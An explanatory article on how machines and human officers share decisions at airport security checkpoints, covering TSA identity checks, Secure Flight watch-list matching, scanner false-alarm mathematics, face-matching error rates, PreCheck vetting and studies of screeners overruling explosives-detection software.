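# How cameras, scanners and human guards share decisions in airport security

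## The checkpoint as a chain of machine and human decisions

Airport security screening is the inspection of passengers and their belongings for weapons, explosives and other prohibited items before they reach an aircraft. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for screening. Congress created the agency in November 2001, after the September 11 attacks. TSA officers screen passengers at most airports, and contractors do it at a few under the same procedures. About 660 million passengers and 2 billion bags went through screening in fiscal year 2014, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The European Union sets common rules for its member states, and national authorities certify the people who apply them.

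Most of this work now passes back and forth between machines and people. A screener is a trained officer, employed by the state or a contractor, who reads scanner images or searches people and bags. An alarm is a machine's signal that a person or bag may carry something forbidden. Alarm resolution is the process of determining whether the alarm was right, and it ends in clearance or refusal.

### From the document check to the gate

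The traveller first puts a driving licence or passport into a reader called CAT-2, the second generation of TSA's Credential Authentication Technology, while a camera takes a photo. Software compares the live face with the picture on the document. According to TSA's *Facial Recognition Technology*, the unit also helps the officer at the podium judge whether the document is genuine, and confirms the traveller's flight status and vetting status (the outcome of checks run before the trip). The officer then directs the traveller to standard screening, enhanced screening or PreCheck, a lighter process for people TSA has vetted in advance. Anyone may decline the photo, and the officer then checks the ID without face matching.

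Under the procedure in TSA's *Touchless ID*, the officer goes back to the standard identity check when the software finds no match, so a mismatch alone does not lead to refusal. At Tampa International Airport on August 15, 2024, for example, the unit indicated a mismatch and an officer inspected the licence by hand. Police arrested the traveller, who, TSA (2024) reported, was trying to use identification and a boarding pass meant for someone else. According to a version of TSA's *Frequently Asked Questions* archived in 2020, staff could use other sources, such as public databases, to identify people who had lost their ID, but did not let anyone into the checkpoint whose identity they still could not verify.

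Officers do less in newer lanes. In PreCheck Touchless ID, travellers show only their faces and "the officer just waves them right into the checkpoint", a TSA spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). TSA planned to bring the system to 65 airports in spring 2026. Good Morning America reported in 2026 that TSA was also testing eight lanes of eGates, automatic barriers for the identity check, at Charlotte Douglas International Airport.

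After the podium, the traveller and the bag go through separate screening. The traveller goes through a metal detector or a body scanner, which uses millimetre waves to reveal metallic and non-metallic objects under clothing. The scanner's software detects possible threats and marks their location on a monitor attached to the machine. With this software, TSA no longer needs an officer in a separate room to view body images. The traveller walks on unless either machine alarms, in which case a screener pats the traveller down to resolve the alarm. Travellers can generally ask for a pat-down instead of the machines, though TSA denies this option to some people whose boarding passes mark them for enhanced screening.

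Meanwhile, a belt carries the bag into an X-ray machine. Older machines produce flat images, while computed tomography (CT) scanners produce a three-dimensional image that the screener can rotate. TSA's *Computed Tomography* describes software that automatically detects explosives in CT images. The bag usually either clears or goes to a secondary search, which is a follow-up check by hand, by another scan or by a trace test. In a trace test, a screener swabs the bag or the traveller's hands, and a machine analyses the swab for explosive residue. Only some arrangements let the screener dismiss the software's alarm from the image alone.

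The equipment a traveller encounters depends on the airport. *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026), from the trade group Airlines for America, reports TSA's forecast that, at current funding, CT scanners will not be in place system-wide until fiscal year 2049, and CAT units not until 2042. Any judgement about US checkpoints therefore covers a mixture of old and new lanes, and will for a long time.

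If a screener still cannot decide about a passenger after a search, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) requires that the passenger be kept out of the restricted area or be screened again "to the screener's satisfaction". A cabin bag that leaves the same doubt must be rejected or screened again. (The Commission has since revised the regulation, with the latest relevant changes made by *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* in February 2026.) US screeners must likewise deny passage to any person or item that has not gone through the prescribed procedure. Ordinary screeners do much of the searching, but GAO lists alarm resolution among the duties of lead and supervisory officers as well.

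A checked suitcase takes a different route and may reach the aircraft without any screener having looked at it. *Overview of Deployed EDS Technologies* (Martz and Crawford, 2009) describes three levels of screening. Level 1 is the explosive detection system (EDS), a scanner whose software raises an alarm on material that may be explosive. If there is no alarm, conveyors carry the bag to the plane. Otherwise, the image goes to a screener at Level 2, who may override the software and clear the bag based on the image, a step called on-screen alarm resolution. Bags that the screener does not clear go to an inspection room, Level 3, where staff examine them directly or run a trace test. Bags that staff cannot clear go to a bomb disposal team. Faults lead to more human attention, since a bag can skip the image stage after a jam or tracking error and go straight to the inspection room.

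The main screening decisions are over by the time the traveller reaches the gate. People and property pass through screening to enter the area beyond the checkpoint, which US rules call the sterile area. Airlines must still generally refuse to transport anyone who does not consent to a search.

### Four functions, and who performs them

"Automated" is too blunt a word for a chain like this. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can give each one to a person or a machine, wholly or by degrees. Three checkpoint devices sort quite differently:

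| Device | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face matcher (CAT-2) | Machine reads the ID and takes a photo | Machine reports match or mismatch | Officer accepts the traveller or checks further | Officer |
| Body scanner | Machine scans the body | Machine marks a spot, or nothing | Procedure: an alarm means a pat-down | Screener |
| Trace detector | Screener takes the swab | Machine reports alarm or no alarm | Screener, under a set procedure | Screener |

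The body scanner's third cell matters most to a designer. Screeners don't decide whether an alarm deserves a pat-down, because the rule requires one, so whoever sets the software's sensitivity in effect decides how many people screeners will touch. With the trace detector, the human weakness comes earlier, in the swabbing. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (1999) described the reliability of that manual step as uncertain, but judged it reasonable to have machines do the visual search in bag scanners, since people do it unreliably. It also pointed out that developers settle which tasks go to people and which to machines while they build a system. An airport that installs the system mostly inherits those choices.

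The division of work can also depend on whether the machine raises an alarm. When a checked suitcase triggers one, people do much of the analysis and make nearly all of the decisions. Otherwise, machines perform all four functions, including delivering the suitcase by conveyor. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes human work and does not simply replace it. This applies to the Level 2 screener, who sees only bags that software has already flagged.

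### Why nearly every alarm is false

Two rates describe any detector, human or machine. The hit rate is the share of real threats it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless people or bags it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a machine that flagged every bag would have a perfect hit rate.

The two are tied together by a threshold. In the account that Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, take from signal detection theory, each inspection yields some amount of evidence for a threat. Bags with threats tend to yield more of it than harmless bags, but the two distributions overlap. An alarm follows when the evidence exceeds the threshold. Lower the threshold and more real threats clear it, along with more shampoo and chocolate; raise it and both rates fall. Only a better detector,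 one that pulls the two distributions apart, can improve one rate without harming the other. The usual measure of that separation is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

What a screener facing an alarm needs to know, though, is a third quantity, the predictive value: the share of alarms that are correct. It depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all people or bags that carry a threat. With prevalence p, hit rate H and false alarm rate F,

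predictive value = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F).

Imagine a detector with a 75% hit rate and a 7% false alarm rate, and suppose first that 12% of bags hold a threat. Out of 10,000 bags, 1,200 hold a threat, and the detector flags 900 of them. It also flags 616 of the 8,800 harmless bags. About 59% of its alarms (900 of 1,516) are therefore correct, so a screener has good reason to take each one seriously.

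If one bag in a million holds a threat instead (also an invented figure) and the detector is unchanged, 100 out of 100 million bags hold a threat. The detector flags 75 of them, along with about 7 million harmless bags, so roughly one alarm in 93,000 is correct.

Moving the threshold does not rescue the situation. The table keeps the same invented detector, with d′ at 2.15, and shifts only the threshold:

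| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Correct alarms, 12% prevalence | Correct alarms, one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 43% | 1% | 85% | 1 in 23,000 |
| Middle | 75% | 7% | 59% | 1 in 93,000 |
| Lenient | 90% | 19% | 39% | 1 in 214,000 |

With the strict setting, alarms are four times as likely to be correct, but more than half of the threats are missed. These rows also assume that evidence varies equally for harmless and dangerous bags, which Sterchi and colleagues found to be wrong for professional screeners reading X-ray images. On the curve they estimated, raising the hit rate from 75% to 90% would raise the false alarm rate from 7% to about 40%. Software may follow a different curve, which a buyer cannot identify from a single pair of hit and false alarm rates supplied by a vendor.

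The conclusion depends somewhat on the one-in-a-million figure. If "threat" includes forgotten pocket knives and water bottles, prevalence is much higher and many alarms are correct. For explosives, it is hard to find a believable prevalence that changes the conclusion. Even at one bag in 10,000, only about one alarm in 930 from this detector would be correct. At the original prevalence, a perfect hit rate would raise the share of correct alarms only from 1 in 93,000 to 1 in 70,000, while cutting the false alarm rate tenfold would raise it to about 1 in 9,300. Martz and Crawford note that because most EDS alarms are false, people in the field often treat the probability of an alarm and the probability of a false alarm as the same number.

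Nearly every explosives alarm in airport operation is false. In a 2013 report on checked baggage, a committee of the US National Academies found that TSA put a high priority on detection and knowingly accepted the resulting false alarms. TSA estimated that each percentage point of the false alarm rate cost the government millions of dollars a year, mainly in staff time. The committee also reported that false alarm rates at airports could be well above those in certification tests, so a design that budgets staff from the certified rate may provide too few people. It added that false alarms weaken security, because staff who are busy resolving them are not watching for anything else.

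Such alarms are still useful evidence of a threat. An alarm from the hypothetical detector multiplies the odds of a threat by 0.75/0.07, or almost 11, regardless of how common threats are. A bag that sets off an alarm is therefore one of the riskier bags a screener will clear that day, which is why the National Research Council called the decision emotionally charged and wanted managers to support the screeners who make it.

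Compliance is how often a person acts on a machine's alarm, and reliance is how often a person treats the absence of an alarm as clearance. The two rates can differ, especially when threats are rare. The invented detector misses a quarter of all threats, but if one bag in a million holds a threat, only about one in 3.7 million of the bags it clears does. Screeners therefore almost never see a bad result from trusting it to clear bags, and they almost never find a threat when they act on its alarms. The National Academies committee cited studies suggesting that high false alarm rates may make screeners less likely to identify a real threat, because they have come to expect a harmless cause.

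## Deciding who gets closer screening: identity checks, watch lists and officers' suspicion

How closely screeners examine a passenger usually depends on a decision made before the passenger leaves for the airport. In the United States, a TSA programme called Secure Flight compares airline passengers with government lists and assigns each one a screening level, and staff at the checkpoint mostly carry out that decision.

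### From the reservation to the boarding pass

Airlines used to check passengers against watch lists themselves. TSA began taking over the job in January 2009 and finished in November 2010, according to GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014). Airlines now collect each passenger's full name, date of birth and gender, and send them to TSA with the itinerary about 72 hours before departure, or as soon as they can for later bookings. Software compares these details with two subsets of the Terrorist Screening Database, the government's consolidated list of known or suspected terrorists. People on the No Fly List may not board, and people on the Selectee List must receive enhanced screening.

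The software first removes possible matches who are on the Cleared List. These people have applied to the government for redress and quote a redress number when they book. Analysts review the remaining matches by hand, sometimes with classified sources. As with checked suitcases, they look only at what the software flagged. If they cannot rule a match out, the airline receives an "inhibited" message and may not issue a boarding pass. Staff can still resolve the case at the airport by sending corrected details or calling Secure Flight.

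On December 25, 2009, a man who was not in the database tried to detonate an explosive on a flight to the United States, and TSA responded by selecting more passengers for closer screening. Since April 2010, its analysts have turned current intelligence into rules, which US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs against its data on international travellers. Passengers who fit the rules get enhanced screening even though no one suspects them individually. Three offices of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, review the rules every quarter. In April 2011, TSA added the Expanded Selectee List, which covers the other suspected terrorists in the database whose records include a full name and date of birth. TSA left out partial records because they could have produced many more mistaken matches, a decision similar to setting a scanner's threshold.

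The accuracy of the matching is harder to establish. In 2014 GAO found that TSA did not measure the extent of matching errors and lacked timely, reliable information even on the errors it knew about. Confirmed matches show that the system finds some listed people, but calculating its hit rate also requires a count of those it missed.

### Who may raise or lower the level

Secure Flight returns one of four results for each passenger. The last column shows what published rules and audits establish about changing that result at the checkpoint.

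| Result | What follows | Officer's room to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not board | No boarding pass | No published power to admit the passenger |
| Selectee | Enhanced screening: a pat-down, plus a trace test or search inside bags, electronics and footwear | No published power to lower it |
| Cleared | Standard screening | May raise it on a belief the officer can explain |
| PreCheck eligible | Expedited screening | May raise it on a belief the officer can explain |

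The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) prohibits airlines from overriding an instruction to withhold a boarding pass or to mark a passenger for enhanced screening, unless TSA explicitly authorises it. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes regulations, still included the ban in its copy of the rule, which it last checked in February 2026.

An officer may raise a passenger's screening level based on an "articulable belief". TSA's procedures, as quoted in the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Granting Expedited Screening through TSA Pre® Improperly* (2015), define this as a belief that the officer can put into words, based on observations that suggest a threat. If the officer still holds the belief after assessing the situation, the officer should report it to a supervisor, who decides what to do next.

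In June 2014, an officer checking documents recognised a traveller from media coverage as a former member of a domestic terrorist group who had been convicted of murder and offences involving explosives. The traveller's boarding pass showed eligibility for PreCheck, and a supervisor told the officer to take no further action and let the traveller through the PreCheck lane. The DHS Office of Inspector General concluded that the officer had followed procedure but had not felt empowered to redirect the traveller. The officer thought that an articulable belief required physical or verbal signs, and the traveller showed none.

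TSA accepted the recommendation to clarify the authority of officers and supervisors to send PreCheck passengers to standard lanes, and had issued guidance on articulable belief in November 2014. One lesson for designers is that written rules that let officers escalate screening should cover what an officer knows as well as what the officer sees, and should state whether a supervisor's refusal is final.

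Neither the regulation nor the two audits describes any discretion for an officer to lower a selectee to standard screening, though TSA keeps some details of its procedures secret. The documented way to lower the level is to get a new result from Secure Flight. When an airline submits corrected details, the earlier result becomes void and the airline must wait for a new one. If the name on an ID varies significantly from the boarding pass, the officer refers the passenger to TSA's Identity Verification Call Center, which can have Secure Flight vet the new information. A person at the airport can therefore supply better evidence for a lower level, but the decision is still made centrally, through Secure Flight. Other parts of the screening chain also allow more freedom to add scrutiny than to remove it.

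There was one large exception for standard passengers. Under Managed Inclusion, which TSA piloted in October 2012 to manage queues at busy times, TSA randomly directed some passengers without PreCheck eligibility into the expedited lane. This policy lowered their screening but did not authorize individual officers to do so for people they judged harmless.

Officers do not always carry out binding instructions correctly. GAO found that they made errors in applying Secure Flight results between May 2012 and February 2014, although the number and details are secret. TSA's inspection officials blamed many checkpoint failures on weak supervision, and observed that officers on this tedious, repetitive post were more likely to take shortcuts without proper supervision. At five of the nine airports GAO contacted, officials reviewed such errors and acted on the causes, but TSA had no system for doing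 this nationwide. Credential Authentication Technology removes one opportunity for error, because the officer no longer has to find the result on the boarding pass.

### Matching the face to the name

Secure Flight vets a name, so its result is only useful if the document check confirms that the traveller is the person named. That is difficult to confirm by eye. In 2012 a TSA official told Congress that officers could encounter at least 2,470 variations of identification. From May 2012 through July 2013, TSA denied 1,384 people entry to the sterile area because of identity checks, and officers made 852 referrals to airport police over suspect documents, faces that did not match or suspicious behaviour. GAO pointed out that TSA would not know how many people had flown on fraudulent documents unless those people came to its attention for another reason.

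Face matching automates part of the comparison in two ways. CAT-2 compares the passenger's face only with the photo on their document, which is called one-to-one matching. PreCheck Touchless ID uses one-to-many matching, searching a gallery of stored faces for the one at the podium. According to TSA's description of the field trial, CBP prepares templates (numerical descriptions of faces) from photos that passengers previously gave the government. It compares these with a template of the live photo and returns the result to the checkpoint. In both systems, the officer learns whether the software found a match.

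Two errors are possible. In a false rejection, the software fails to recognise the right person; in a false match, it accepts the wrong one. False rejections are visible because they create work, while a false match looks exactly like success. The size of the gallery matters too. If each comparison has a probability f of a false match and the comparisons are independent, the chance that a stranger matches at least one of N people in the gallery is

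1 − (1 − f)^N,

or roughly N × f when that product is small. Take an invented f of one in 100,000. Against one document photo, a stranger has a one in 100,000 chance of a false match. Against a gallery of 2,000 people, the chance is about 2%. One-to-many systems therefore need a stricter threshold or a small gallery, and a stricter threshold rejects more of the right people.

The staff time taken up by false rejections is easy to estimate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 2,000 passengers an hour use face matching and the software falsely rejects 1% of them. Officers must then make 20 manual checks an hour. At 90 seconds each, these take half an hour of one officer's time, which a busy checkpoint can probably spare. Keeping officers attentive is harder. Impostors are rare, so nearly every rejection will be false, as with explosives alarms, and an officer will reasonably come to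 assume that bad lighting or an old photo is the cause.

An overall rate can also hide differences between groups of passengers. Suppose the software falsely rejects 3% of one group, which makes up a fifth of the passengers, and 0.5% of everybody else. The total is still 20 an hour, but 12 of the 20 come from the smaller group. Its members are six times as likely as other passengers to face a second check, and they account for most of the apparent mismatches that officers see. The average does not reveal this difference, so the contract should require false rejection and false match rates for each group, measured with the airport's own cameras and lighting.

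SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* (2025) reports that CAT-2 face matching was in use at 250 US airports by November 2025. Touchless ID was available at only 15 in January 2026, when TSA announced its spring expansion. The service is open to PreCheck members who opt in, fly with a participating airline and have uploaded a valid passport to their airline profile, according to Aviation Week's *TSA Expanding Touchless Facial Recognition To 65 Airports* (2026).

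Whether face matching will stay optional is in dispute. According to a paper from Senator Jeff Merkley, a sponsor of a bill on the subject, TSA planned to expand it to 430 airports and eventually make it mandatory. The Record, a news site, reported on the paper in May 2025. The same month, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, stressed that participation must remain optional and called for better procedures to protect privacy and the accuracy of results.

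For now, travellers may still decline a face scan, and TSA promises that they can do so without delay or negative consequences. Many may not know this. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Comply to Fly?* (2025) drew on scorecards submitted by travellers. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA’s Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), 99% of these travellers received no spoken notice of the right to opt out, and half did not report seeing a sign. The figures do not give a reliable rate for all passengers, because the respondents chose to take part and the League, an advocacy group, had campaigned to make people aware of the right. They are still good reason to doubt that officers routinely mention the choice.

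Declining may also achieve less in a one-to-many system because, as TSA acknowledged, a passenger who refuses the live photo at a Touchless ID podium may still have a template in the gallery. Airports also need enough staff to make declining a real option. If 5% of the 2,000 passengers in the invented example declined, officers would have to do 100 more manual checks an hour, five times as many as the software's errors caused. If an airport plans only for false rejections, passengers who decline will have to queue, despite the official promise about delays.

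### Trusted travellers and random selection

PreCheck is based on the idea that information about a person can replace some of the physical search. Members keep their shoes, belts and light jackets on, and normally walk through a metal detector instead of a body scanner. Applicants supply biographic details and fingerprints, which TSA checks against intelligence, law enforcement and immigration records. A conviction for any of 28 offences disqualifies them. Other agencies also supply lists of low-risk people, including members of the armed forces and of CBP's trusted-traveller schemes. About 5.6 million people were eligible through these lists in April 2014.

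TSA also gave expedited screening to some people who had never applied. In 2011 Secure Flight began scoring some frequent fliers on their travel data, and in October 2013 TSA extended the scoring to all passengers who were neither high risk nor already on a PreCheck list. Passengers with better scores were more likely to get expedited screening on that flight. GAO reported that TSA wanted half of all passengers to be eligible by the end of 2014, up from a goal of a quarter the year before.

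The scoring rules let the traveller in the 2014 case through, although the person's convictions would have caused an application to fail. The DHS Office of Inspector General recommended that TSA limit PreCheck to known members of trusted populations. TSA refused, arguing that intelligence or law enforcement agencies would have put the traveller's name forward for a watch list if they had thought the person posed an elevated risk to aviation. It also pointed to other safeguards in the PreCheck lanes, including dogs, random hand swabs and officers who watched passengers' behaviour. The inspectors answered that someone who is on no watch list is not necessarily low risk. In later testimony, the office called TSA's refusal a continuing security vulnerability.

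The inspectors' argument is stronger. A watch list names people because of evidence that they are dangerous, and most people are absent from it because nobody has investigated them. PreCheck applicants have at least undergone a check they could have failed. This is a reason to base lighter screening on vetted membership, but it doesn't settle how much lighter that screening should be.

Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist who contributed to PreCheck's design, argues for going further in *Bigger isn't always better when it comes to airport security* (2026). He objects to TSA's plan to put CT scanners in every lane, because they cost up to $800,000 each, compared with up to $65,000 for a two-dimensional X-ray machine, and are slower. Jacobson would use CT scanners only in standard lanes, leave the older machines in PreCheck lanes and spend the savings on enrolling more people, perhaps by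 making membership free. If 70% of screened travellers were eligible for PreCheck, TSA could run more expedited lanes, save on staff and equipment, and concentrate on the passengers it knows least about.

The argument depends on how much vetting lowers the risk. Suppose every lane has a hit rate of 80%, so that screening misses 20% of threats. A reform puts 70% of passengers in vetted lanes with a hit rate of 60%, and the savings raise the hit rate in the standard lanes to 85%. All these figures are invented. The outcome changes with the risk that a vetted passenger poses:

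| Risk per vetted passenger, compared with others | Share of threats in vetted lanes | Threats missed after the reform |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 19% | 20% |
| One half | 54% | 28% |

If vetting cuts the risk tenfold, the reform saves money without reducing security, but if it only halves the risk, screening misses noticeably more threats. Jacobson considers CT wasteful in PreCheck lanes if the older machines can serve there without loss of security. The article includes no test results that settle whether they can, and Jacobson accepts that CT can find threats that older machines may have missed. Free membership could also change the result, because a scheme that reaches 70% of travellers would include many people unlike those who first paid to join.

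Random selection guards against mistakes in judging which passengers are a threat. DHS built an automated random process into Secure Flight that picks passengers for enhanced screening. Redress does not exempt anyone from it, and PreCheck members may still get standard or enhanced screening on any given trip. The protection is limited, since a process that picks 2% of passengers at random will on average pick only 2% of attackers. Its value lies mostly in deterrence, which TSA had no data on when GAO examined the question in 2017. Random selection also benefits the passengers selected, because when some are chosen by chance, a selectee marking alone is weak grounds for suspecting anyone.

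### Behaviour detection officers as sensors

TSA also used behaviour detection officers, who watched passengers approach and pass through the checkpoint for signs of stress, fear or deception. According to Kudrick, Caggiano and Speed (2015), in *Human Factors within the Transportation Security Administration*, officers worked from a list of behaviours with thresholds, and a passenger who crossed a threshold received further attention from the officer or the police. The officers usually worked in pairs. They sent passengers to additional screening and called the police if more signs appeared there or another problem came up, such as a suspected false document.

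This is in effect an alarm system with a human sensor, and it can be assessed like a scanner. Kudrick and colleagues, two of whom worked for TSA, noted that the list of signs could be long and that watching a moving crowd for them was tiring enough to harm performance. But fatigue is a secondary concern if the signs are uninformative. An indicator is useful only if different officers can recognise it consistently and it is more common among people with hostile intentions than among passengers who are late, ill or afraid of flying.

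In 2013 GAO reported that TSA had not demonstrated that officers could identify its behavioural indicators consistently, and that decades of published research cast doubt on detecting deception by observation. It recommended that TSA limit the programme's funding until it had scientifically validated evidence. In July 2017 GAO found that TSA had no valid evidence for most of the indicators, which included how a person swallowed and how wide their eyes were open. TSA also had no data for fiscal year 2015 on whether the programme detected or disrupted threats.

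TSA held that such cues may reveal an intent to do harm and help it find passengers who warrant a closer look. DHS rejected the 2013 recommendation but later reduced the programme's funding. In the summer of 2016 TSA began moving the specialists into the ordinary screening workforce, partly because a new law required it to use them for passenger and baggage screening. They took posts such as the document check, where they could still observe and talk to passengers while doing another job.

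GAO's findings mean that nobody could state a hit rate or a false alarm rate for the method, though they do not prove that experienced officers never notice anything useful. This weakens TSA's earlier defence of PreCheck, which had counted behaviour detection at 87 airports among the safeguards. An officer who acts on an articulable belief must at least give a reason that a supervisor can weigh. A score from a list of unvalidated signs looks more objective, and a supervisor is less likely to notice that it means little.

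## Dividing the decision on a bag between software and screener

Cabin bags go through a scanner whatever the passenger's screening level, and a screener, software or both decide whether someone should open them. Airports divide that decision in several ways, and the division affects how many threats a checkpoint finds and how many harmless bags it searches, even with the same scanner and staff.

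### What each machine reports

A plain X-ray machine produces images, usually coloured by approximate type of material, and the screener does all the interpreting. Multi-view machines show the bag from more than one angle. A CT scanner without detection software also produces only images.

The software in an explosive detection system (EDS) assesses what items are made of. The scanner may be a CT machine, but many checkpoints run explosives software on multi-view X-ray machines. When the software alarms, it typically draws a red frame around the suspicious area, which shows the screener where to look but not why. According to the National Academies committee, false alarms commonly occur when the software mistakes a harmless substance for a dangerous one, or merges several harmless items into one object that meets its criteria for a threat.

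APID software detects objects such as guns and knives, mostly by their shape. When the software marks an object as a knife, a screener can usually tell from the image whether it is one, but cannot identify the chemistry of a marked substance in the same way. This is the main argument for letting screeners dismiss alarms for objects but not for substances.

A bag that passes the explosives software may still contain a gun. That is tolerable for a checked suitcase, which the passenger cannot reach during the flight. An airport that wants software to clear cabin bags without a screener, as it does suitcases, needs software that detects weapons as well as software that detects explosives.

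### Four arrangements compared

How software and screeners share the decision depends on whether screeners view every image or only those with alarms, and whether they are allowed to dismiss an alarm without a search.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the software alarms on 80% of bags with threats and 10% of harmless bags. Screeners who are allowed to dismiss alarms send 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones to secondary search. When screeners also view the images without alarms, they find half of the threats the software missed and stop 3% of the harmless bags. Secondary search never fails. The checkpoint handles 1,000 bags an hour, an image takes 10 seconds to view and a search takes three minutes.

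| Images viewed | What happens to alarms | Threats found | Harmless bags searched | Screener-hours per 1,000 bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Screener may dismiss them | 82% | 4.7% | 5.1 |
| All | Every alarm leads to a search | 90% | 12.7% | 9.1 |
| Only those with alarms | Screener may dismiss them | 72% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Only those with alarms | Every alarm leads to a search | 80% | 10% | 5.3 |

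To see where the first row comes from, take 100 threats. The software alarms on 80, and the screener sends 72 of those to search. The screener also finds 10 of the 20 that the software missed, which makes 82. In general,

threats found = H × c + (1 − H) × u,

where H is the software's hit rate, c is the share of true alarms that the screener sends to search, and u is the share of missed threats that the screener finds in images without alarms. The same formula gives the harmless bags searched, with the software's false alarm rate in place of H and the screener's rates for harmless bags in place of c and u. Searching every alarm sets c to 1, and alarm-only viewing sets u to 0.

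In this example, letting screeners dismiss alarms lowers detection by 8 percentage points and spares 8% of harmless bags a search, whichever images they view. Having screeners view the images that raised no alarm increases detection by 10 points and sends only 2.7% more harmless bags to search, but it takes two and a half hours of viewing for every 1,000 bags.

If one bag in a million holds a threat, searching every alarm takes about a million extra searches, or 50,000 screener-hours, for each additional threat found. Viewing every image takes about 38,500 screener-hours for each additional threat. An airport that can make only one of these improvements should therefore choose to view every image, but the advantage is small. If an image took 15 seconds to view instead of 10, the two would take about the same time for each additional threat. Neither figure includes the attacks that a more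 thorough checkpoint might deter.

Assuming that secondary searches are perfect favors the arrangements that rely on them most. If every search found only 80% of threats, all four detection rates would fall by a fifth and their order would stay the same. The order could change if a heavier workload made searches less accurate. With full viewing, searching every alarm would keep six or seven screeners searching continuously, compared with two or three if screeners may dismiss alarms. If the heavier workload cut search accuracy from 100% to 91%, the extra searches would not increase the number of threats detected overall.

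Sending 5% of bags to secondary search appears feasible without extra staff, while 20% is impractical, according to *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) from the Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications (CASRA), a Swiss organisation that studies screeners and develops training software for them. In the example, both arrangements that allow alarms to be dismissed send fewer than 5% of bags to secondary search. The two that search every bag with an alarm send between 5% and 20%, and an airport using them would probably have to hire people, add search tables or accept longer queues.

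Under the 2015 EU regulation, a cabin-baggage screener who receives an uninterrupted flow of images may normally view them for no more than 20 minutes before spending at least 10 minutes away from them. Full viewing therefore requires screeners to rotate between the screen and other work, such as searching bags. Alarm-only viewing leaves gaps between images, so the limit would rarely apply.

Better software changes the comparison more than faster screeners do. If the software's false alarm rate falls from 10% to 5% and its hit rate stays at 80%, letting screeners dismiss alarms spares only 4% of harmless bags a search but still lowers detection by 8 percentage points. Searching every bag that sets off an alarm, with no other viewing, would mean searching 5% of harmless bags, which matches CASRA's lower marker. In 2021 CASRA put the false alarm rates of explosives software for cabin bags at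 6% to 20%. Some updated multi-view systems already combined hit rates above 80% with false alarm rates below 10%, and airports and manufacturers expected CT systems to get below 5%, so the case for dismissing alarms on screen was strongest with the older machines.

### What happens when screeners may dismiss alarms

The example assumes that screeners dismiss only one true alarm in ten. Experiments with professional screeners suggest that they dismiss far more when the alarm is for explosives.

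Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, ran two experiments with screeners at two international airports. They compared screening without explosives detection software, screening with software whose alarms the screener could resolve on screen, and automated decision, in which every bag that triggers an alarm must be searched. Combined detection by screener and software was better with automated decision than with either alternative. The combined false alarm rate was slightly higher, but the researchers considered it acceptable for a working airport.

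The software helped new screeners more than experienced ones. Experienced screeners already detected complete bombs well without it, and they improved only at detecting explosive material on its own. Screeners with less than a year in the job improved substantially at both. The two groups also differed in how familiar they were with automated aids, so it is unclear from the experiments how much of the difference came from experience. Still, an airport with high staff turnover has more reason than most to install explosives software.

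A later simulation, described in CASRA's 2021 newsletter, varied the quality of the software and let screeners dismiss its alarms. One version had a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 20%, similar to multi-view machines then in use. Another had rates of 60% and 5%. With the first version, screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms on the harder explosive targets. An airport would therefore catch more of these targets through alarms if it bought the weaker software and searched every alarm (60%) than if it bought the stronger software and let screeners overrule it (about 43%).

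CASRA also tested a third version, which simulated an airport that uses the explosives software on only a quarter of bags, chosen by the risk of the passenger and flight. This cut the software's overall hit rate to 21% and its false alarm rate to 5%. Combined detection was lower than with either of the other versions. Risk-based activation may deter attackers because they cannot predict it, but it gives up most of the detection the software could provide.

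Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) give the most detailed rates in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*. They tested 100 screeners from one international airport and analysed data from 98. The screeners worked without software on easier images, with software on easier images, or with software on harder images. The software detected 75% of bombs and had a false alarm rate of 9%. Screeners knew these rates, practised on 56 images with feedback, and then had up to 15 seconds for each test image.

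| What screeners did | Easier images | Harder images |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped bags with true alarms | 58% | 46% |
| Stopped bags with false alarms | 13% | 8% |
| Stopped bags with bombs that the software missed | 40% | 18% |
| Stopped harmless bags without alarms | 9% | 3% |

Screeners added information to the software's alarms, since they were four to six times as likely to stop a bag with a true alarm as one with a false alarm. With the easier images, they also found more bombs than screeners without software. But in both groups, the screeners and the software together found fewer bombs than the software would have found alone.

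Putting the measured rates into the formula gives a rough estimate of how much the choice of arrangement could matter. The estimate assumes that screeners would behave the same way under each arrangement.

| Images viewed | What happens to alarms | Bombs found, easier images | Bombs found, harder images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Screener may dismiss them | 54% | 39% |
| All | Every alarm leads to a search | 85% | 80% |
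| Only those with alarms | Screener may dismiss them | 44% | 35% |
| Only those with alarms | Every alarm leads to a search | 75% | 75% |

With the invented figures, full viewing with dismissal narrowly beat a system that searched every alarm and ignored all other images. With the measured rates, it does much worse. The result turns on whether screeners find more threats in images without alarms than they lose by dismissing true alarms, that is, whether

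(1 − H) × u > H × (1 − c).

If software detects 80% of threats and screeners find half of those it misses, the two together catch more than the software would alone only if screeners send more than 87.5% of its true alarms to search. If the software detects 90%, they must send more than 94%. As software improves, it leaves fewer threats for screeners to find, so each true alarm they carelessly dismiss cancels out a larger share of what they add.

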